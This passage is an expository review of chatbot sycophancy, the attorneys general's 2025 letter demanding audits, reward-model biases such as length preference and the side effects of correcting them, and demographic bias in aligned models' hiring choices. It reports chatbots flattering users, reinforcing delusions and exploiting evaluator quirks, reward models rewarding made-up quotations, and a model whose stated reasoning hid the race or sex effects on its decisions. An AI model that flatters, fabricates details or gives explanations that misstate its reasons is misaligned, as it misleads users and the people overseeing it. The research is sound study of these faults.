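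One experiment suggests that the treatment itself may also differ. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly and compared them with the originals on questions of fact and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions, and 11.9 points higher when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness. Two models they trained to write coldly did about as well as the originals or better. These results are strong evidence that warmth caused the additional errors. However, the experiment tested expressions of sadness rather than disability, and its messages came from a test set rather than from patients.

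There is little research on people with a mental illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and in the seventh, chatbots reinforced the delusions of simulated users to varying degrees. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations and classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. That figure alone doesn't show whether the chatbots flattered these users more than others. A claimant would need rates of harm for people with and without a mental illness. American courts have also disagreed about how far disability law applies to online-only businesses.

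Breaking results down by group, as lawyers do, would still have been useful to OpenAI. The company has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, according to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a psychiatric case report. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. Even if the update had harmed all of them, the average rating would hardly have changed, and some of them might have given its responses a thumbs-up.

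### The attorneys general's letter

In the United States, state attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. On December 9, 2025, a group of Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the makers of several companion chatbots, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "delusional" to mean false or misleading outputs, including a chatbot's claims to be a real person. The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

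Unusually for a legal document, the letter describes how a training method goes wrong. The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which may involve exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. An alignment researcher would recognise this as evaluator exploitation. The definition's wording closely resembles that of Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. The attorneys general add that training on human feedback tends to favour answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones, and that giving too much weight to thumbs ratings can make this worse.

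OpenAI publicly explained its mistake on May 2, and seven months later officials cited that explanation for their point about ratings in a warning about possible violations of the law. In *Mobley*, by contrast, Workday withheld its bias tests from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had directed the testing. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less.

The Attorneys General name four legal duties: to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They also suggest that some conversations may break criminal laws, such as those against encouraging suicide, or rules against giving mental-health advice without a licence. They link chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. Their letter does not establish any violations, and a court would still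 have to decide whether a chatbot caused a particular death.

The first three duties fit the April update better than discrimination law does, because none requires a comparison between groups. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and admitted that it had said too little in its release notes, which would be relevant to a failure-to-warn claim. In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable danger. OpenAI had an alternative, the previous version, and restored it in about a day. This test resembles the third step of a disparate-impact claim, except that the alternative must be safer rather than less unequal.

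The letter describes children, the elderly and people with mental illness as especially vulnerable users. Age and disability are protected characteristics, but the attorneys general mention these groups to show how serious the harm can be. They say that flattering chatbots have also harmed people who were not previously vulnerable, which would weaken a discrimination claim but strengthens a claim that the product is unsafe.

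### The audits they demanded

The letter makes 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. Several concern testing:

- Companies should test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results before launch.
- Independent auditors should examine the models, and state and federal regulators should be able to review the audits.
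- Academics and civil society groups should be able to evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

Other demands address companies' incentives. Companies should separate decisions about safety from those about revenue, train the people who rate answers to recognise sycophancy, recall a model if they cannot stop its dangerous outputs, and notify users who have been exposed to those outputs.

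The letter created no new law, so attorneys general could enforce its demands only under existing statutes. Inside Investigator, a news site, described the letter as a response to President Trump's executive order on state regulation of AI and reported that the signatories were threatening civil and criminal prosecution. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues took a different view of the law from the attorneys general, calling sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm." They suggested that regulators require audits before release.

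Flattery was still common after the deadline. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (May 2026), Klem and Peters described each of 1,000 Reddit conflicts to chatbots twice, once from each side, and asked whether the person writing was at fault. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it cleared both people. This test does not rely on another AI to judge tone, and a chatbot that flatters every user equally still fails it.

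The results depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Gemini 3 Flash cleared both sides in 21% of conflicts in the consumer app, compared with 10% through the programmers' interface (API) with randomness set to the minimum. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 38% and 22%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 43% in the app and 89% through the API. Most published tests of sycophancy use the API, so their results may not apply to the product the public uses.

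Sycophancy results also depend on the test. Klem and Peters note that one benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of several models and another ranked it the least, because the first measured agreement about facts and the second how far a model protects a user's self-image. The attorneys general's letter did not specify a test, a way of accessing the model or a maximum rate, so a company could choose the benchmark on which its chatbot looks best. New York City's bias audit rules at least prescribe a calculation.

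## Length preference in reward models and attempts to remove it

Length preference is one of the easier reward-model biases to test for, because words can be counted, whereas researchers disagree about how to measure flattery. Developers have worked hard to remove it. In a test of five reward models, only the oldest still favoured long answers, while the four newer ones gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy. Removing one bias can also make another worse. In one experiment, a penalty on length made a chatbot more confident and less accurate. The researchers also proved that testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such side effects.

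### Short, padded and wrong answers

Longer answers are often better, so a reward model that scores them higher does not necessarily prefer length itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using grade-school maths problems, whose solutions stay correct however much padding they contain. A language model attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words, and had the model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length preference should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or padded.

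| Reward model | Picks the short correct answer | Picks the padded correct answer | Picks the padded correct answer after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The 2023 DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two answers were about the same length. It picked the padded answer 84% of the time because that answer was longer. The newer models identified the correct answer fairly well, but their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

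On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied questions and answers, longer answers still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa, 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama. This differs from the maths test result but doesn't contradict it, because answers in the benchmark differ in quality as well as length, and some of the long ones deserve their scores. The maths test is better evidence of bias, but it covers only one kind of question.

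The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction that does not require retraining. The researchers recorded the reward model's internal activations for padded and short correct solutions, and used the average difference as the direction representing length. They then removed the component along that direction from the activations before the model computed a score. This closed most of the gap for three of the newer models, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama was too small to be significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

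The same technique worked on a bias against hedging. All five models generally preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer was the hedged one. The technique did not work on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the models preferred agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also weakened their preference for agreeing with users who were right.

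### Biases nobody had listed

Tests like these can only find biases that someone already suspects. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to search for unsuspected biases in Skywork-Llama 8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

1. A language model looks at sample answers with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score, such as a closing summary.
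2. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and a separate AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which one is better.
4. The program keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, generates variations on them, and repeats the process.

The researchers counted a feature as a bias if it raised the average reward and the judge preferred the version without it. They searched 20 topics and checked by hand that people would also dislike the features, which left 17 candidates from seven topics. Ten of these held up on new questions.

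The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words, which appeared when users asked for opinions on politics. One of the initial sample answers contained a typo, so the program tested spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. It then tested repeated words, which lowered the score further, and extra spaces, which raised it. Other confirmed biases could do more harm. When users asked about plausible but invented events, the reward model rewarded quotations attributed to a named official without a citation. The researchers then tested made-up details more generally, and these raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the version containing them in only 16% of comparisons. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the model rewarded descriptions of the mistakes that get people caught.

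Some of the results depend on trusting the judge. One of the ten biases is suggesting that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice.

The search also showed that a reward model's preferences can vary by topic. Turning an answer into a list added 2.3 points when users asked for how-to guides but almost nothing across a broad mix of questions. Averaging the scores would hide this preference, just as pooling the data hid the disparities at individual pymetrics positions.

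Some biases in a reward model will not reach the chatbot trained with it. If the chatbot never puts three spaces between words during training, it can't be rewarded for doing so, even if the reward model would score that highly. The researchers acknowledge this. An audit of the reward model can therefore find problems that never affect the chatbot, and it can also miss some that do.

### Subtracting length from the score

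Once developers know about a bias, the obvious fix is to subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed a simple version of this fix:

corrected score = original score − g × length

The number g is how much the score rises per unit of length when the other measured features stay the same. Developers estimate it by linear regression on an audit distribution. If they repeat the regression on the same cases with the corrected score, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction will therefore always pass a test for length preference on the data used to calculate it.

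An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a reward model scores answers by this formula:

score = quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Original score | Score without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

Answer A is long, careful and good, while answer B is short, overconfident and poor. A wins under the original score, partly because its reward for length offsets B's reward for confidence. Once the developer removes the length term, B wins by 4 to 3.5, and the quality of the winning answer falls from 3 to 1. Confidence now decides the result, although its weight is still 0.5. A chatbot trained on the corrected score would learn to write more answers like B.

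Removing the confidence term as well would fix this example, since A would then win 3 to 1. But a real reward model may respond to dozens of features, and developers can subtract only the biases they know about.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a chatbot trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the quality of the answers changed, and whether any bias changed other than the one they meant to correct.

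| | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | Success | Contaminated success |
| **Quality stays the same** | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| **Quality falls** | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for a clean one, because the answers do get better while a new problem grows unnoticed.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature was partly useful. Length, for example, is useful when a hard question needs a long answer. The developer can tell these causes apart by subtracting different fractions of the estimated amount and retraining each time. If some fraction produces better answers than the original reward did, the correction was too large. If none does, the developer has probably removed something that made the answers better.

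Whether a correction works can also depend on whose judgments are in the audit data. Human and AI evaluators may reward length to different degrees, so a correction based on one group's choices may succeed where one based on the other's fails.

### Why a fixed audit cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the audit.

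The proof describes four situations with the same reward model, the same correction and the same audit answers. Only the chatbot that the developer is about to train differs. The reward is quality plus length plus confidence, and the correction removes length. In the audit answers, the three features are unrelated. In each chatbot's own answers, length may go together with confidence or quality. Training uses the standard penalty for straying from the starting model. If we set the strength of that penalty to 1 and measure each feature in standard deviations, the correction makes the trained chatbot's answers shorter by 1, and:

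change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence)

change in quality = −(correlation between length and quality)

Both are correlations within the starting chatbot's answers. If its longer answers tend to be more hesitant, pushing it towards shorter answers also makes them more confident.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
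|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

An auditor who looks only at the reward model and the audit answers would see identical results in all four rows. (The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence where this table has −0.5, so confidence falls instead of rising. The researchers' definition counts any change in another bias, including an improvement, which makes "substitution" a slightly misleading name for some cases.)

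The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. There is an exception when the audit consists of the starting chatbot's own answers. An auditor who knows the strength of the penalty can then predict what training will do by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. This works poorly when training pushes the chatbot towards answers it used to write very rarely.

A second theorem shows that an auditor can identify the outcome by measuring quality and the other biases in both trained chatbots' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. In practice, quality is hard to measure when there is no answer key, as there is for maths problems but not for advice about opening a restaurant. Even a perfect result would cover only the biases that the auditor thought to measure.

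### A penalty on length that produced overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, with the Skywork-Llama reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and ran the training four times at each setting.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
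|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. But the chatbot also expressed more confidence while getting far more trivia questions wrong, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty did not affect confidence or accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

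One likely reason is that hedging takes words. Fein and colleagues had found that this same reward model strongly preferred blunt answers, and the penalty further favored answers without phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The experiment does not establish that dropping such phrases explains the lost accuracy, though. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the shorter answers may have left out something that helped the chatbot answer correctly. Under the researchers' scheme, the result would count as harmful substitution in either case, since confidence rose and quality fell.

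The researchers also chose the size of the penalty themselves instead of estimating it from the reward model, which already gave padded maths answers lower scores. The experiment therefore shows what a length penalty can do to one small chatbot, and a more carefully measured correction might do less harm.

Rewarding shorter answers could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, presumably because explaining what someone did wrong takes longer. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the chatbot gave in to users.

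### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training. None included enough evidence to show that it had succeeded without making another bias worse.

In five of the 30 fixes, the quality of answers fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the reviewers' retests. Publications for another 12 reported that answers improved after training or selection with the corrected reward, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure this change in quality. Nobody measured whether a trained chatbot had become more confident. The fixes may have worked, but their publications do not rule out that they failed. The reviewers applied the same standard to the correction by Fein and colleagues, which some of the reviewers had helped to write.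 In their retest, it improved answers with four of five reward models.

The other method they retested estimates the overall trend between length and reward across many questions and removes it. On a set of everyday requests, this reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. That average is misleading because, among answers to the same question, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three had a stronger length preference than before, in one direction or the other. On maths problems, all five favoured longer answers. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of several maths answers gave the right result 3.6 percentage points less often than before the correction.

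A small invented example shows how the overall correlation can vanish while a strong preference remains.

| Question | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, shorter answer | 100 | 6 |
| Easy, longer answer | 200 | 3 |
| Hard, shorter answer | 400 | 7 |
| Hard, longer answer | 500 | 4 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, but for each question the shorter answer scores three points higher. Training compares answers to the same question, so it would push the chatbot towards short answers.

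Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a correction should test it with at least two different starting chatbots and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. A developer can run a version that needs less compute and no training, by generating many answers to each question and examining the ones that the corrected reward model ranks highest.

### Deleting race and deleting length

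Removing race from a hiring or lending model has a similar problem, since proxy variables such as postcodes can carry the same information. Suppose a lender's past scores were 10 points lower for Black applicants than for equally creditworthy white ones. Black people make up half of all applicants, but 80% of those in the north of the city and 20% of those in the south. A model trained on these scores with race as an input will learn to subtract 10 points for being Black and nothing for living in the north.

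If the lender deletes race and retrains the model, the best the model can do is subtract the average penalty in each area, which is 8 points in the north and 2 in the south. Black applicants then lose an average of 6.8 points (80% × 8 + 20% × 2), and white applicants lose 3.2. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.6, but white applicants in the north now also lose 8 points because of the lender's old prejudice.

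In both cases, correcting for one feature fails because other features are correlated with it. Inspecting the model can give false reassurance, because it would correctly show that the lender's model does not use race or that the developer's gives length zero weight. Lawyers who bring disparate-impact claims already look at outcomes as well as inputs, and Lamparth and colleagues are asking alignment researchers to do much the same.

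The mechanisms differ, however. When the lender retrains, the model gives more weight to postcode. When a developer subtracts length, the chatbot starts writing different answers, while the reward model gives confidence the same weight as before. The postcode also brings back part of the original bias against the same people, so the lender could detect the problem by measuring the racial gap again. The length penalty did shorten answers, so a developer who measured length again would find nothing wrong, and would have to measure confidence to discover the new fault. An employer faces a similar risk if a change that narrows a racial gap widens an age gap, which New York City's audit would not reveal.

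The two corrections also have different purposes. Treating long answers unfairly wrongs nobody, so the only reason to remove length preference is to get better answers, and a correction that makes answers worse has failed. The ban on racial discrimination protects people, and it applies even if using race would make a model's predictions more accurate. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race to correct a disparity, but a developer can adjust reward scores for length as far as the evidence supports.

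### One constraint for four biases

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied one method to length preference, sycophancy, "concept bias" and discrimination against protected groups. A model with concept bias relies on irrelevant topics, for example by assuming that any restaurant review mentioning food is positive.

Their aim is a reward that would stay the same if only the irrelevant feature changed. An answer should get the same score whether it uses 50 words or 100, provided that nothing else about it differs. Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ in a single respect, and these are hard to produce. The researchers therefore used a weaker condition, that the scores should be statistically independent of the feature. For length, they sort answers into groups by word count and add a penalty to the reward model's training:

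total loss = errors in predicting preferences + λ × differences in scores between groups

The penalty is zero if short, medium and long answers all have the same distribution of scores. λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with predicting people's choices. For discrimination, the groups are 60 sets of demographic terms that appear in the text.

Requiring a reward model to give long and short answers equal scores resembles requiring equal selection rates, and it has the same weakness. If long answers in the training data really are better, equal scores would be a mistake. A "conditional" version partly avoids this problem by comparing preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

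To test sycophancy, the researchers planted a bias in a small dataset by adding "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After ordinary training, a chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of questions. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. The test shows that the method can reduce a verbal habit, but the user always suggested the correct answer, so it didn't examine whether the chatbot would contradict users who are wrong.

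For length bias, chatbots trained with the method won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary length penalty. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version nearly eliminated concept bias and improved accuracy. On film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 74% to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

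To test for discrimination, the researchers asked chatbots to make decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, and measured how much race, gender and age affected the answers. The average effect fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional version and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when the question only hinted at a person's traits, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional version. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested each bias separately and did not report whether a chatbot trained to ignore length became more sycophantic or overconfident.

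### What preference data cannot identify

Methods of this kind depend on knowing which features are irrelevant, and preference data may not contain that information. Suppose that in every pair of answers an evaluator saw, the longer one was also more complete, and the evaluator always chose it. A reward model that scores answers by word count and one that scores them by completeness would both predict these choices perfectly. Collecting a million more such pairs would not help decide between them. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that researchers cannot fully identify the causes of people's choices from the choices alone, without further assumptions or experiments.

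Wang, Zhao and colleagues partly concede this. They describe independence as only a necessary condition. Every reward model that ignores length will satisfy it, but so will some that take length into account. For example, a reward model could favour long answers to half of all questions and short answers to the other half, and length would have no overall relation to the score.

Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. The padded maths solutions and the rewrites in the automatic search each deliberately changed one feature, as a replay test does with a job application. But rewriting can change other features too, since a model that pads an answer may also add a clarifying explanation or an error. The evaluator in the example above could settle the question more directly by comparing a long answer that leaves something out with a short, complete one.

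## How alignment training changes hiring decisions about race, sex and disability

Changing one feature at a time can also show how a language model treats job applicants. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, ran a version of this test on 29 models. Models with alignment training favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates, and they did both more strongly than the same models before that training. American law treats the three effects differently and limits how an employer may correct them.

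### 70,800 choices between two candidates

Wang and colleagues used public data on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, to create 100 fictitious candidates for each. They made eight versions of every résumé, one for each combination of sex (male or female), race (Black or white) and disability (disabled or not), and stated all three in a block near the top. They then gave each model 70,800 pairs of résumés and had it pick one candidate from each pair.

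The candidates in a pair also differed in education, grades, experience and skills, so the researchers estimated how much each difference counted:

log odds of choosing candidate 1 = sum of (weight × difference between candidates 1 and 2)

If two candidates differ only in sex, the log odds of choosing the woman over the man equal the weight for sex. Among the 20 aligned models, this weight was 0.119 in women's favour, so the models chose women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13).

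| Candidate | Weight | Chosen, compared with an otherwise identical candidate | Wins in 100 such contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | +0.119 | 13% more often | 53 |
| Black, against white | +0.079 | 8% more often | 52 |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | −0.066 | 6% less often | 48 |

Every aligned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability varied more between models, and some favoured disabled candidates, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

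The researchers compare the advantage for women to an extra year of education, and the advantage for Black candidates to eight months. These comparisons make the effects sound large partly because the models gave little weight to a year of education. The models gave over four times as much weight to a year of work experience, so the advantage for women is worth less than three months of work experience.

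The effects of race, sex and disability are roughly additive, so a disabled Black woman would be chosen about 14% more often than a non-disabled white man with the same qualifications. An audit that compared only those two groups would miss the disability penalty. When a résumé listed no work experience, the models chose disabled candidates about 11% less often than non-disabled ones, compared with 7% when it listed some.

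Human employers behave differently from the models. A review of 169 experiments with fictitious applications found that Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than white ones, disabled applicants got 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, and women got 4% more than men. The comparison is loose because employers in such experiments can usually respond to any number of applicants, while the models had to choose one of two. The racial gap was only about 9% in the experiment with 83,000 applications to large American companies, which is similar in size to the models' preference but in the opposite direction.

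### Before and after alignment training

Ten of the aligned models had a publicly available base version, trained only to predict text. Comparing the two versions of each model isolates the effect of everything developers did afterwards, including training on sample answers and on preference judgments. The last two columns of the table show each weight divided by the weight on a year of work experience, which gives the years of experience that would offset it.

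| Candidate | Before | After | Equivalent experience before | Equivalent experience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Black candidates | 1.9% more often | 10.1% more often | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates | 3.4% less often | 8.3% less often | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |

Wang and colleagues report that alignment training increased the weight for women by 396%, the weight for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. But the base models barely responded to anything in the résumés, including qualifications, and alignment training also increased the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Much of the amplification therefore comes from models learning to use the information in a résumé.

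During alignment training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the weights on qualifications. The disability penalty grew more slowly than those weights, so a disabled candidate now needs less extra experience to make up for it. But when two candidates have the same experience, the aligned model is more likely than the base model to reject the disabled one.

### Training data and internal representations

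To find out why disability fared worse, the researchers examined 110,295 conversations about safety from the alignment data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and sex in 5.8%. The gap was wider in conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than sex and 40% less often than race.

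They also changed one label on a résumé, such as "non-disabled" to "disabled", and measured how far the change moved the model's internal activity towards choosing that candidate. At the final layer, alignment training had shifted the effect of the labels for women and Black candidates in their favour, and had shifted the effect of the disability label against disabled candidates.

This evidence fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups defended most often in their training data, but it does not establish it. The Olmo data contained more advocacy on race than on sex, yet women had the larger advantage across all the aligned models. The researchers could test the idea by adding conversations about disability to the training data, retraining the model and repeating the hiring experiment.

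### Realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found preferences for women and Black candidates, but only under some conditions. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added details of a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points.

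They suspected that diversity slogans in the company's description caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they deleted the slogans. The models also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups at historically Black colleges, so removing candidates' names would not have been enough to prevent the bias.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checked such explanations for discrimination would find no sign of it.

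In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose who should get promotions, loans, university places and other benefits. The models chose women 56.4% of the time but treated ethnic groups almost equally. When choosing who should face layoffs, evictions and other harms, they picked men only slightly more often than women. The preference for women therefore appears in several kinds of test and depends less on the set-up than the preference for Black candidates does.

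In the choices about benefits that Rozado studied, the order of the candidates mattered as much as their sex, and the candidate listed first won 57.2% of the time. An alignment researcher would call this a plain error, but discrimination law would not normally cover it.

### Reward models and demographic labels

Reward models may be one source of the bias. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a small model on conversations that never mentioned people, so that it began with little demographic bias. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train it against a reward model. Its answers became more helpful, but race and sex had more influence on its yes-or-no decisions about people. This is good evidence that optimising for a reward can amplify group differences even if no developer intends it.

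The reward model also gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. That alone need not affect training, which compares answers to the same prompt. If every answer about a man gets one extra point, the same answer still scores highest. But if the reward model gives higher scores to sympathetic answers for women and to practical ones for men, training will make the chatbot answer men and women differently.

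These higher scores for white and male prompts are in the opposite direction to the hiring results, so they cannot be a simple explanation of those results. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) likewise found that reward models' preferences changed when researchers added a demographic statement such as "I am a woman" to otherwise identical text.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models tended to give low scores to words for groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. One possible cause is training against harmful content. If many of the rejected answers in the training data abuse a group, a reward model may learn to penalise the group's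 name as well as the abuse.

### Stereotype scores that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models with pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. After a sentence about a grandmother, for example, one might have her baking and the other repairing a motorbike. An unbiased reward model should give the stereotypical sentence the higher score about half the time. The table shows the published scores for one reward model, Skywork-8B, converted to percentages.

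| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Occupation | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The pooled total of 49% looks unbiased only because the model avoids racial and religious stereotypes about as much as it favours gender and occupational ones. Pooling also hid differences for the positions that pymetrics screened.

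Of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 preferred occupational ones, and none had the opposite preference in either category. Seven favoured racial stereotypes and seven avoided them. Reward models that scored higher on a standard benchmark were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes but not gender stereotypes, so developers cannot assume that a higher-scoring model is less biased.

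Two tests of the same bias can also give conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between sentences with male and female pronouns, but of the five models the researchers studied closely, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes.

Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model's choices less relevant. In 56% of pairs, InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotypical one that made sense in context. This resembles the overcorrection of length preference, but the effect disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked the model to continue the text.

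None of this explains why aligned models favour women. One might expect a reward model that favours women in stereotypical roles to disadvantage a woman who applies to be an engineer. Researchers have not shown which reward model, if any, produced the hiring preferences.

### Whose opinions and whose English

The people who judge a model's answers may pass on their own views to it. Rozado suggests that developers recruit evaluators from an unrepresentative group, or train models on text from elite institutions that emphasise correcting disadvantage. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for possible answers to American opinion surveys with how 60 demographic groups had answered. The models agreed best with people from the South and people with less formal education, which does not fit Rozado's theory well. However, the reward models are old, with most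 of the data dating from 2024, and a match on survey questions does not show how a model would treat a job applicant.

The same reward models did worse on questions testing for stereotypes about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring their scores closer to that group's opinions.

Reward models also respond to dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English (called African American Language in the paper), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. A program translated 1,843 prompts, along with their preferred and rejected answers, into that variety. On average, the models scored the preferred answer higher about 4 percentage points less often in the translated versions than in the originals. For a request for a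 partner's phone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but the answer that gave the PIN higher in the translated version.

All 17 reward models also scored mainstream English higher than its translation into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. But the translations may sound unnatural. On text written by people, nine reward models scored the African American English version higher, six scored the mainstream one higher, and two favored neither. These texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they were not a good test either.

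A preference for replying in mainstream English is not clearly an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. Lower accuracy on African American English is harder to defend, because its speakers would get worse answers.

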